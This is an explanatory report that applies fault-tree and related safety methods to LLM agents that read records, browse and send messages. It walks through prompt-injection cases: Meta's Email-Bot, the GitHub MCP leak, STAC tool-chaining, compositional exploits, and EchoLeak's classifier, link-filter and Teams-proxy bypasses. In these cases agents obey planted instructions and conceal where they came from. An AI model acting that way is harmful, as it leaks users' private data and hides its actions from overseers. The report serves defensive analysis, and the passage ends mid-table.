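# Safety analysis of language model agents that read records, browse and send messages

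## How these agents are built and what a safety analysis asks

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a plausible continuation. An agent runs such a model in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as looking up a record or sending a message. Ordinary software carries out the action and feeds back the result, and the model then proposes the next action. These proposals are called tool calls, and the functions the software can run for the model are its tools. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and browse the web.

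Long before language model agents existed, engineers developed safety analysis for missiles, reactors and aircraft, to work out how a machine with many parts could do serious harm before an accident happened. Agents also have many parts, often from different makers, and each part may have passed its own review. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, reviewed 128 papers on agent security and argue that defences around single components cannot deal with the problems that come from joining a model to ordinary software. They list incidents in which attackers used agents to get into private code repositories and users' bank accounts. A safety analysis of an agent therefore examines which combinations of events and conditions would end in serious harm, and how likely each combination is.

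### One request, from question to email

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's support agent that order 4417 is late and asks it to find out whether the carrier has delays and email the answer. A typical agent would handle the request like this.

| Step | What acts | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer, in a chat window | The message, which the loop software puts before the model together with the shop's instructions and a list of tools |
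| Plan | The language model | A short plan and a tool call: look up order 4417 |
| Read | The database tool | The order record, with name, home address, email address, items and carrier |
| Fetch | The web tool, after a second tool call | The text of the carrier's service page |
| Draft | The language model | A third tool call: send an email, with recipient, subject and body |
| Check | The gate for actions | A decision to allow the call, block it or escalate it to an employee |
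| Send | The email tool | The message, to a mail server outside the company |

The model only produces text. The loop software recognises some of that text as a tool call and runs it, so the model never accesses the database or the mail server directly. The model's context is everything it receives on a given pass. After each tool call, the software adds the result to the context and runs the model again, so this exchange takes four passes, three ending in a tool call and the last in a reply to the customer. The gate for actions is a check that allows, blocks or escalates a proposed tool call before it runs.

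Kim and colleagues divide such a system into the model, its memory, its tools and the external environment that the tools reach. They also distinguish a planner, which breaks the task into steps, from an actor, which carries the steps out. In the shop's agent one model does both jobs, while larger systems use separate models. Kim and colleagues also classify tools as retrieval tools, which collect information, or execution tools, which change something. This distinction is useful but can mislead, because a retrieval tool can also send data out. When the model fetches a web page, it writes the web address, which can contain data, and the request carries that data to someone else's server. The web tool is therefore an outbound channel (any route by which data can leave the system), like the email tool.

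An agent's permissions matter as much as its messages, although a table of messages doesn't show them. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) describes an agent as a model, a set of tools, an environment in which the tools run, and the authority that comes with that environment. The shop's database tool probably holds a password that opens every customer's record, although this request concerns only one order. Goel attributes much of the risk to such excess authority.

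### Why a web page can change an email

When the model drafts the email, its context holds the shop's instructions, the customer's message, the order record and the carrier's page in a single sequence of text. Labels may mark where each piece begins, but nothing inside the model enforces these boundaries, because it computes each next word from the whole sequence. This also makes the agent useful, since the email the customer asked for depends on the carrier's page.

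The shop did not write the carrier's page, so the page is untrusted content, meaning text or images that reach the model's context and that an outsider may have written. Suppose someone has added a line to the page telling support agents to copy the customer's name and address to a "claims" mailbox before answering. The model receives that line in the same sequence as the shop's own instructions and may act on it. Prompt injection means placing instructions in untrusted content that the model follows as if its user had given them. Kim and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection, because the attacker never talks to the agent, and use *direct* for malicious text that an attacker inserts into the user's own input.

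Goel tested prompt injection on a small scale, using an agent with five tools, including a command line, that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (since superseded). With instructions planted in the files it was reading and no defences in place, the agent went beyond its task in nine of ten runs. Ten runs of one set-up cannot establish a rate for other agents, but they show that prompt injection can work without unusual conditions.

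An attacker can also target an agent without planting instructions. Kim and colleagues list malicious data as a separate route of attack, such as a harmful software package or a false value where the agent expects a payment detail. If the carrier's page listed a fraudster's telephone number as the helpline, the agent would copy it into the email, and a filter that looks for commands would miss it.

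The shop's agent combines private records, untrusted content and an outbound channel, which are the three conditions for data theft. Kim and colleagues rate agents on seven dimensions of flexibility, including how far the agent can trust its inputs, how sensitive the data it can reach are, who decides the order of steps, and what actions it can take. Each added freedom makes the agent more useful but also gives an attacker more ways to exploit it. The shop could reduce its exposure by confining the agent to a fixed list of carrier pages, but the agent could not then look up a carrier missing from the list.

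### Loss, hazard and failure

Safety engineers give "hazard", "failure" and "accident" distinct meanings, though people use the words almost interchangeably in everyday speech. Most of the reasoning about agents depends on these distinctions.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as harm to something the system's stakeholders value, if they find that harm unacceptable. Losses include death, injury and leaks of sensitive information. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss when combined with certain conditions in the surroundings. In the handbook's example of a nuclear plant, the hazard is a release of radioactive material. The plant's engineers can control the release, but not the wind or the distance to the city, which affect whether it kills anyone.

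For the shop, a loss would be a stranger learning where a customer lives. The hazard would be a message containing a customer's address being sent to someone else's mailbox. Like the wind, who reads that mailbox is outside the agent's control.

Leveson and Thomas add two restrictions that rule out many first attempts at defining a hazard. First, a hazard must be a state that the system should never enter. "Aircraft in flight" and "the agent has read a customer record" do not qualify, because aircraft are meant to fly and the agent's job includes reading records. Second, a hazard should not name a component. "The gate for actions missed a bad email" is one possible cause of a hazard, and an analyst who records it as the hazard will tend to overlook the other causes.

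A component fails when it does not do what its design requires. In *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a guide written for NASA, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) distinguish failures from the broader category of faults. They give the example of a drawbridge that opens because its attendant gave the command at the wrong moment. The bridge did not fail, because it opened on command as designed, but its opening was a fault because nobody wanted it open then.

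Hazards can therefore arise when no part has failed. Leveson and Thomas give the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The spacecraft had to shut down its descent engines at touchdown, on a signal from sensors in its legs. Those sensors normally also produce false signals while the legs unfold, but the software requirements did not mention this, perhaps because the software was not due to be running at that stage. The programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software mistook the false signals for a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. The sensors and engines had worked normally, and the software had met its written requirements.

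The shop's agent can get into the same position without any attack on the model. Suppose the database tool returns the full record for any order number, as its specification requires. The email tool sends to whatever address the model supplies, and the action gate blocks only messages that contain card numbers. Someone who has seen order number 4417 on a discarded label asks for the delivery details and gives their own email address. The agent emails them the customer's home address, yet testing each part against its specification would find nothing wrong. The system lacked a requirement that the recipient match the record, and no single part's specification was the obvious place for it. Goel describes the general pattern as a risk of composition, in which the danger comes from the chain of tool calls rather than any single call.

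### Trees of events

A fault tree is a diagram that works back from one unwanted event, the top event, to the combinations of basic events that produce it. A basic event is one that the analyst does not break down any further. AND and OR gates join the levels. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs, and the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. (These gates are pieces of logic and have nothing to do with the gate for actions, which is a piece of software.)

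Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, illustrate all this with a lock in Utrecht and the fish that migrate through it. An underwater camera streams pictures of the water in front of the lock. Members of the public who spot a fish can ring an online doorbell to alert the lock operator, who can also watch the stream directly. The top event is that the lock fails to open for a fish:

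```
Lock fails to open
└─ OR
   ├─ Electricity fails (E)
   └─ Alert fails
      └─ AND
         ├─ Public fails to act (P)
         └─ Operator fails to act (O)
```

In symbols, the lock fails if E ∨ (P ∧ O), where ∨ stands for "or" and ∧ for "and". A cut set is any set of basic events that suffices for the top event, and this tree has five: {E}, {P, O}, {E, P}, {E, O} and {E, P, O}. The last three include events they don't need, since once the electricity is off, it makes no difference whether the public was watching. A cut set is minimal if removing any event from it would leave a set that no longer suffices. Only {E} and {P, O} are minimal.

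The list of minimal cut sets is often the most useful product of the analysis, even before anyone estimates probabilities. A set with a single member, like {E}, means that one event is enough to make the system fail. Stamatelatos and colleagues also advise suspicion of sets whose members are all alike, such as failures of several identical valves, because one manufacturing defect could be a common cause of them all.

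### Independence

How much protection the pair {P, O} gives depends on whether the two failures are independent. Two failures are independent if the probability of both equals the product of their separate probabilities:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) in every case. This simplifies to P(A) × P(B) when A makes B neither more nor less likely, as with two tosses of a fair coin.

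Suppose, with invented numbers, that the public misses one fish in ten and the operator misses one in five. If the misses are independent, both miss a given fish with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. But they watch the same camera, and muddy water hides fish from both. If the operator therefore misses half of the fish that the public misses, the probability rises to 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, even though their individual miss rates are unchanged. If the power also fails with probability 0.01, the lock fails for about 3 fish in 100 when the misses are independent and about 6 in 100 when they are correlated. Separate records for the public and the operator would look the same in both cases, so someone has to examine the occasions on which both were watching.

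### Where the methods came from

Fault tree analysis finds the combinations of events that could cause one unwanted outcome and, where data exist, estimates its probability. According to Rausand (2005), Bell Telephone Laboratories first used it in 1962, on the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. Attack trees, described in Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999), use the same AND and OR logic as fault trees but put an attacker's goal at the root, so that defenders can compare the routes to it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe commands and interactions, including those in which no part has failed. It is based on an accident model by Leveson that treats safety as a control problem.

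Leveson and Thomas argue that fault trees assume that parts behave in combination as they do alone and that failures follow stable probabilities, and that software and people satisfy neither assumption. They also report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that traditional methods found, and many more. That is a strong claim, but they teach the method, and the support they cite is a series of talks at STPA workshops. The drawbridge example suggests a smaller difference between the methods. A fault tree can include an untimely command, and it could also include a missing requirement if the analyst thought of it. Stamatelatos and colleagues themselves warn that a tree contains only the faults its analyst judged realistic. The strongest argument for STPA is therefore about what each method prompts an analyst to look for.

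## Meta's email assistant: three conditions that together allow data theft

The online shop's agent could read customers' records, read web pages written by outsiders, and send email. Simon Willison, a programmer who also coined the term "prompt injection", named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). He argued that an attacker can easily trick such an agent into handing over private data, and listed 17 products affected by such attacks since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route for sending data out. People who connect tools from several makers have no vendor to do this for them, and Willison advises them to avoid combining all three capabilities.

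Four months later Meta turned the idea into a design rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

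If a task needs all three, Meta wants human approval of the agent's actions or another reliable check. The name comes from *The Rule Of 2*, a rule for programmers of the Chromium web browser, who may combine no more than two of these three: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

Meta's third property is wider than Willison's because it includes changing state, which means altering something, for instance by deleting a file, paying a bill or overwriting a setting. An agent might read strangers' messages, have access to a company's accounts and be able to make payments, but have no way to send data out. That agent has all of Meta's properties but falls outside the trifecta. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the wider property because his own version covered only data theft, and prompt injection can do worse.

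### Three ways to stop one attack

Meta's main example is Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that summarises new messages, reads the existing inbox for context and sends replies. An attacker sends the user a spam email containing instructions to collect the inbox's private contents and forward them. If the model follows these instructions when it processes the email, it searches the inbox and then calls the tool that sends new emails.

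Removing any one of the three properties stops this attack, at a different price each time.

| What Email-Bot loses | How the design works | Where the attack stops | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | It processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends | The spam never reaches the model | Help with mail from strangers, including new clients |
| Private data | It runs without sensitive data, for instance in a test environment | The model may obey, but finds nothing worth stealing | Help with the real inbox |
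| Free sending | It writes only to trusted recipients, or sends after a person has checked the draft | The stolen text cannot reach the attacker unless the person approves it | Speed, or replies to new contacts |

An email assistant needs access to email to be of much use. The design without private data suits another of Meta's examples better, a research assistant that browses the web in an isolated browser with none of the user's accounts logged in.

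The trusted-sender design depends on knowing who wrote a text, but the sender's name doesn't reliably identify the author. A friend may forward a stranger's message or lose control of their account. For a coding agent inside a company, Meta suggests filtering every data source by authorship and having people review items that the filter wrongly excludes.

Restricting what the assistant can send looks the most practical for an inbox, but the restriction has to cover every outbound channel. The travel assistant in Meta's example may visit only web addresses returned by trusted sources, never ones it has composed itself, because a composed address can carry data. An Email-Bot that asks before sending mail but freely loads images from the web could still leak data through the image requests.

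### Why the rule applies to one session

The limit of two properties applies to each session because the danger comes from what the model's context holds at one time. Planted instructions and private records both stay in the context after the agent has finished reading them. A new session starts with a fresh context, so the same agent can browse the web in one session and read internal files in another.

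Meta also lets an agent change configuration during a session, but only in one direction. The agent can start on the open web with no access to private data. Before it opens any internal system, the surrounding software disables its communication. After that, the context may hold both a planted instruction and private records, but the agent has no way to send the records out. If the software turned communication back on, all three properties would be present. The software has to enforce the switch because a model that has already read a planted instruction may try to reverse it.

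Starting a fresh context does not protect the agent from untrusted content that an earlier session saved. If the agent saves notes from a web page to a file and a later session opens that file, the outsider's text is back in the context, even though the new session did not browse the web. Anyone applying the rule has to treat stored files and memory as untrusted content if an earlier session wrote them from untrusted sources.

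### The leak as a formula

Willison's three conditions translate into a small fault tree for a leak of private data, with one addition, because a model can also send data to the wrong place without any attacker:

```
Leak = private data AND outbound channel
       AND ((untrusted content AND injection obeyed) OR model error)
```

Write D for private data, C for the outbound channel, U for untrusted content, I for an injection that the model obeys, and M for a model error, such as quoting a confidential thread in a reply to the wrong person. Then

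L = D ∧ C ∧ ((U ∧ I) ∨ M)

Multiplying out the brackets, as in ordinary algebra, gives

L = (D ∧ C ∧ U ∧ I) ∨ (D ∧ C ∧ M)

The tree therefore has two minimal cut sets, {D, C, U, I} and {D, C, M}.

If the designer removes untrusted content, U is false, the first bracket drops out, and L = D ∧ C ∧ M remains. An Email-Bot that reads only friends' messages can still leak them by mistake. Removing private data or the outbound channel makes both brackets false. All three designs satisfy Meta's rule, but removing untrusted content protects less against leaks than the other two. Meta does not claim otherwise, since it wrote the rule for prompt injection and lists agent mistakes among the risks it leaves open. A team mainly worried about leaks therefore has a reason to start with the data or the channel. The vendors on Willison's list mostly closed the channel.

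Three of the cut set's four members, D, C and U, are standing features of the design, so the set offers less protection than its size suggests. In an agent that has all three, theft requires only that the model obey the attacker's instructions. The EchoLeak case covers how likely that is and how to assign probabilities to such a tree.

The formula also assumes that the user is entitled to the data. The stranger who used a discarded label to get a shop customer's address was not entitled to it, so the tree would need a third branch to cover that leak. The calendar assistant discussed later is a fuller example of harm without an attacker.

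### Harm without theft

Meta's original diagram labelled each overlap of two properties "safe". Willison objected to the label on one overlap: an agent that takes in untrusted content and can change state may do harm without touching any private data. The formula for a destructive action bears him out. With W for the power to change something valuable,

Damage = W ∧ ((U ∧ I) ∨ M)

An agent that reads strangers' bug reports and can delete files could wipe out a project even if it has no access to private data and no way to send data out.

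Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers access to any sensitive system, not only to private data. On this reading, the agent that can delete a project's files already has all three properties. An agent without the second property may write and communicate freely, but only where nothing important to its user is at stake, such as in a tightly isolated test system. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

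The reply successfully defends the rule but makes it harder to apply. If "sensitive" includes anything whose alteration would matter, then a single permission, such as the right to delete production files, supplies both the second and the third property. An agent with that permission and one source of untrusted content has all three properties, which puts it over the limit with just two tools. A team that assigns one property to each tool would miss this. The reply also defines importance by what matters to the agent's user, but an isolated agent with free access to the internet could still send junk to everyone else.

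Meta says the rule does not address spam, help to attackers, hallucinations, excessive privileges or the milder results of prompt injection, such as false information in an answer. It presents the rule as a supplement to older principles such as least privilege, which gives each component only the access its task requires. It also cautions that a design that satisfies the rule can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

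### The person who approves

Blind confirmation deserves more than a place on a list of limits, because Meta's way out for agents with all three properties depends on approval, and so does one version of restricted sending. In the fault tree, approval adds a further event H, "the person approves the harmful message", to both cut sets:

L = D ∧ C ∧ H ∧ ((U ∧ I) ∨ M)

How much this helps depends on the approver's miss rate, which researchers can measure as they would for any other component.

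Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of a programming agent's requests to run commands. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone shows little about how often users miss dangerous ones. To measure this, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests.

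An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed. Requiring both the classifier and a tester to approve each command would therefore have let 110 through, a miss rate of 10.4%, only slightly below the classifier's 11.0% on its own.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the requests with its classifier. The testers were also not protecting their own projects, and someone guarding a real inbox may review requests more carefully. But in Anthropic's records of real use, 62% of users had at some point skipped permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

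People did better in a smaller experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, a second relied on a model to review the actions, and the third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and access to private information.

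The third group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points), even though people in the third group wrote their rules before the requests began to pile up. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. At four rules each, the group had 35 people, who together faced 245 overreaching actions, so about 60% went ahead. Given the 20-point difference, people who approved every action let through roughly 40%.

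A 40% miss rate is bad for a safeguard, though Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands more than twice as often. This may be partly because bad requests were more frequent in Yan's simulated day, where more than a third of the actions overreached. Each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to what a real inbox would contain on most days.

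Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the decline over a session as approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention. How closely the software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) monitored agents depended on how risky a task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had. An attack that looks like routine work would therefore get the least scrutiny.

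Even an attentive user needs enough information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave too little information, with some reports in both groups. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. An email draft shows its recipient and text, so Email-Bot's user would at least know what they were approving.

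Asking users to make fewer, larger decisions might also help. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented as a whole, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that they read the plans. However, people also reject plans because they want the work done differently, and users might still miss a dangerous plan.

### When the order of calls matters

The order of an agent's actions can determine whether data leaks, but an AND gate does not represent order. If Email-Bot opens a confidential folder and then answers a stranger, the answer may contain what it found, whereas if it answers first, nothing has escaped. Meta's one-way switch depends on this difference, which a check that examines each tool call separately cannot detect.

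A leak through GitHub's tool server is an example of such a sequence. GitHub is a website where programmers keep their projects in repositories, some public and some private. Its tool server is a program that lets an agent work with those repositories through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, staged the attack on demonstration repositories and reported it in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025).

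The attacker posted an issue (a bug report or request that anyone can file) on a public repository and put instructions in it. The user then asked the agent, running on Claude 4 Opus, to look through the open issues. The agent read the instructions, opened the user's private repositories and published what it found in a proposed change to the public repository. Anyone could then read about the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

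The attack required no tampering with the tools and no bug in the server. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server works through the user's own account, so the agent could reach private repositories even though the request concerned only a public one. This is the excess authority that Goel describes. The application asked the user to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow". Willison points out that this one server supplied all three parts of the trifecta, so counting connected products would not have shown that all three were present.

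Invariant Labs proposes a rule that lets the agent work with only one repository per session. Once the agent has read a public repository's issues, the rule blocks any call to a private one, though it would allow the same call at the start of a new session. The rule can do this because it compares each call with earlier ones. It also blocks legitimate work that spans two repositories, such as copying a fix from one project to another.

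### Harmless calls in harmful sequences

*STAC* (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining; Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how readily agents complete sequences of steps that each look innocent. In one example, the user asks the agent to compress an important document, then to delete the original as a duplicate, and finally to clear out all compressed files, which destroys the only remaining copy. The attacker is the user and no data leaves the system, so checking for the trifecta would not flag the case.

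Li and colleagues used several models to build 483 test cases in settings such as banking, travel and office work. One model planned a chain of two to six tool calls, another ran the calls in a simulated environment and repaired any that failed, and another wrote plausible user requests leading to every call except the last. They ran the cases on agents built from eight models. The agent started with this history, and an attacking model then had up to three turns to persuade it to make the final call. Another model judged the outcome.

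On average, the attack succeeded in 80.0% of cases after one turn and 91.2% after three. Seven of the eight models ended above 90%, while Magistral-Small reached 77.8%. It seldom refused, so Li and colleagues attribute its lower score to limited ability. On average, the agents recognised the malicious intent and refused in about 1% of cases by the third turn.

These figures only partly reflect a failure to recognize danger in a sequence of steps. On a subset of 390 cases, the full method succeeded 95.1% of the time, while a single request for the same final goal succeeded 72.8% of the time. Building up to the goal over several steps added about 22 percentage points, and much of the rest looks like willingness to do as asked. The agents received the earlier steps as history, so the tests do not show whether they would have taken those steps themselves.

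Li and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to weigh harms against benefits over the whole conversation before each call. This lowered the attacks' first-turn success rate from 87.4% to 58.6%. By the third turn, the rate had risen to 86.7%, compared with 93.4% without the defence, because the attacking model kept adjusting its requests.

Vetting each tool before installation may not prevent such sequences. In *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) tested 32 ordinary developer tools with five scanners that examine one tool at a time. The scanners flagged none of them, because no tool contained anything malicious on its own. One tool, for example, checks configuration files and writes a report but cannot use the network. Another posts reports to a team's web address but has no permission to read password files. An agent that runs the first and then the second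 can send the passwords out in the report.

Agents running on three successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash completed harmful chains in 72.9%, 79.4% and 84.5% of 354 trials each, from oldest to newest. Shah and Kathrotia call this a scaling law. Three models from one family are weak evidence for a law, but their explanation is plausible: a model that plans better and recovers from errors also finishes more harmful chains. Success rates varied widely by type of harm. The oldest version succeeded in over 94% of trials for most types but in only 5.7% for hidden network tunnels, where it usually stalled partway.

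Thirty of the tasks are relevant to Meta's session limit. In these, the agent changed a test or build file that did nothing during the session but took effect in a later automated run. The oldest version succeeded in 8 of them. A fresh context would not have prevented the harm, because it came from the changed file.

Banning dangerous tools would not have solved the problem either, because Shah and Kathrotia's 100 ordinary developer tasks used the same 32 tools as the harmful chains. Their defence, CompGuard, gives permissions to one tool at a time and withdraws them when that tool finishes. It also records which files and settings hold secrets and which later files derive from them, so it can block the posting tool from sending a report derived from a password file. The operating system enforces the limits on files and network access, so an agent cannot get round them by rewording a command.

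CompGuard stopped every chain that reached a restricted action, although in one trial 18 bytes reached a test listener on the same machine before the software shut the tool down. Agents completed 98 of 100 ordinary developer tasks with CompGuard and 91 without it, partly because its limits cut short some aimless exploration. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the defence and the tests, so its perfect score still needs confirmation against attackers who know how CompGuard works and try to defeat it.

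## EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot: a fault tree of a real vulnerability

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their own email, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of a security company, reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal this material by sending an employee a single email. The employee only had to ask Copilot a question later, without opening the email or clicking on anything. Ravia (2025) described the attack for Aim Labs in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, after Microsoft had fixed it. Willison (2025) counted it as another case of his lethal trifecta.

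Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers, and in June the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. The only reported use of EchoLeak to steal data was the researchers' demonstration.

The flaw is CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a database record of the flaw, lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 ("critical") from Microsoft and 7.5 ("high") from the US National Vulnerability Database. In both scores, the attack counts as easy and as needing no action from the user. The scores differ on whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component, which Microsoft says it does, and on whether the attacker can also alter some data.

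### What had to go wrong

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation. When an employee asks a question, software searches the mailbox, documents and chats for relevant passages and puts them into the model's context. Anyone can send an employee an email, so the search can place an outsider's text beside internal documents.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public material without reproducing it, so the details below come mainly from Aim Labs' account. Five things had to happen for the attack to succeed.

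| Condition | What stood in the way | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot retrieves the email | One email is irrelevant to most questions | The email was long and covered many common workplace topics |
| The email reaches the model | A classifier trained to detect planted instructions | The email addressed its instructions to the human reader and never mentioned AI |
| The model writes private text into a web address | Only the model's own resistance to such instructions | The model followed them |
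| The address stays in the answer | A filter that removes outside links | The answer used a less common way of writing links, which the filter did not recognise |
| Something requests the address | A browser rule that lists the domains from which the page may load images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list fetched any address it received |

The last two conditions formed the outbound channel, because Copilot could not send email on its own. Browsers load an image from its address automatically, without a click from the user.

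After finding the gap in the link filter, Aim Labs researchers could produce a link that leaked data if the user clicked it. They then tried an image, but the browser rule blocked it. They searched the permitted domains and found a SharePoint service that would pass the request on, but only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams service did the same without an invitation. The email also included an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer did not reveal where the instructions had come from.

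### Building the tree from the top

The formula for Email-Bot had two minimal cut sets. EchoLeak is an instance of the one that involves an attacker, which consists of private data, an outbound channel, untrusted content and an injection that the model follows. Microsoft had put checks around the channel and the injection, so a useful fault tree for Copilot has to break those two elements down further.

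The analyst first chooses the top event, and a workable choice is "private text from a Copilot session reaches an attacker's server". Like a hazard, the top event should not name a component, which rules out "the classifier misses a malicious email". "Copilot leaks data" is too broad because it would also cover an employee pasting an answer into the wrong chat.

The next step is to find only the immediate causes. Copilot has to follow the attacker's instructions and write an answer that includes a web address with private text in it. The link filter has to leave the address in. Something then has to request the address. The leak needs all three, so they go under an AND gate.

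Two of these causes break down further. The attacker's instructions shape the answer only if retrieval selects the email, the classifier misses it and the model follows it, so these three events go under another AND gate. The request can leave by any of the three routes that Aim Labs found, so those go under an OR gate. The SharePoint route has its own AND gate because it also requires that the user has accepted the invitation.

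```
Private text reaches the attacker's server
└─ AND
   ├─ Attacker's instructions shape the answer
   │  └─ AND
   │     ├─ Retrieval picks the email (R)
   │     ├─ Classifier misses it (X)
   │     └─ Model obeys it (O)
   ├─ Link filter leaves the address in (F)
   └─ Something requests the address
      └─ OR
         ├─ User clicks a link (K)
         ├─ Teams fetches an image address (T)
         └─ AND
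            ├─ SharePoint fetches it (S)
            └─ User has accepted an invitation (V)
```

The tree can stop here because each remaining event concerns one component or one user action. It omits Copilot's access to private data, which was a permanent feature and would only add the same letter to every cut set. F appears once because the same gap let through both links and images. If separate filters had handled them, the tree would need two events.

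In symbols,

L = R ∧ X ∧ O ∧ F ∧ (K ∨ T ∨ (S ∧ V))

and multiplying out the bracket gives three minimal cut sets:

- {R, X, O, F, K}, the version that needs a click;
- {R, X, O, F, T}, the version that needs none;
- {R, X, O, F, S, V}, the version that needs an accepted invitation.

### Which single change breaks all three

A change stops every version of the attack if it prevents an event that is in all three sets. R, X, O and F are in all three. Closing the Teams route does not stop every version, because the attacker could still use a link and hope that someone clicks it.

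X and O are poor candidates because they depend on statistical models. A better classifier misses fewer emails, but nobody can show that it misses none. Ravia argues that an email written like a request to a colleague is inherently hard to recognise as an attack, and that good examples for training a classifier are scarce. The same difficulty applies to the guardrails his company sells.

Ordinary software can rule out R or F. It can rule out R by never letting Copilot combine email from outsiders with internal material. Reddy and Gujral note that the attack then "fails by design". But this restriction would make Copilot much less useful as an office assistant. An employee who asks whether a supplier's offer fits the project budget needs both the supplier's email and the internal budget. Summarising recent email also requires combining strangers' messages with private ones.

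To rule out F, the display software could block every link and image the model composed, and add links to source documents itself. Users would lose some convenience but could still ask about anything. A filter that checked only whether an address belonged to Microsoft would not be enough, because the Teams address did. The guarantee would hold only while the tree stayed complete. If Microsoft gave Copilot a tool for sending email, the top event would have a new branch that the display software could not block.

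Reddy and Gujral compare eight defences in a table, with a tick or a cross for each step of the attack. They present the comparison as theoretical and ran no experiments. Their table has a cross for keeping outside email away from internal answers, in the column for automatic data theft, although their text says the same measure would defeat EchoLeak. A fault tree shows that the two judgements are consistent, because keeping the email out does not stop an image from loading but does prevent the attack from reaching that step. A defence needs to remove only one event from each cut set, so counting ticks underrates this measure. It also overrates a strict browser rule, which has ticks for images, proxies and automatic theft but does not stop the version of the attack that uses a click.

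### What a review of each part would find

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts by listing the ways each part of a system could fail, then works out how each failure would affect the whole system. Analysts often also score each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect, and multiply the scores to rank what to fix first.

An FMEA of Copilot, done in the usual way with one failure at a time, might have looked like this.

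| Part | Possible failure | Effect while everything else works |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Picks an irrelevant outside email | A worse answer |
| Classifier | Misses a planted instruction | The model may obey, but the filter removes the address |
| Link filter | Misses an unusual way of writing links | An outside link appears in an ordinary answer |
| Browser rule | Permits a domain that fetches other addresses | None, since no answer contains such an address |

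Each row in the table looks minor because another part of the system contains the damage. The Teams service might not appear, since it belonged to another product and fetching addresses was its normal function. No row covers the combination EchoLeak required, in which the classifier, the link filter and the browser rule all let the same message through.

Christian Schneider, a security architect (not the Schneier who described attack trees), uses EchoLeak to make this point in a conference talk, *Every Component Passed Review*. He says that email handling, retrieval, the model call and the tool connections had each passed review, and that what went wrong "wasn't a bug". The first claim describes a common pattern well, but the second goes too far. A link filter that misses a documented way of writing links has a bug, and Microsoft's entry in the vulnerability catalogue classes EchoLeak as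 a failure to neutralise special elements in output. A careful FMEA could have found the gap in the filter, and closing it would have removed F from every cut set. But FMEA is weak at ranking here, because it gives a team with fifty minor findings no reason to fix that one first. The fault tree does give a reason, because it shows that F is in all three cut sets.

### Putting numbers on the tree

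The following figures are illustrative and treat the events as independent, so the probabilities under an AND gate multiply.

| Event | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| Retrieval picks the email for a given question | 0.2 |
| The classifier misses it | 0.05 |
| The link filter leaves the address in | 0.1 |
| At least one outbound route is open | 0.1 |

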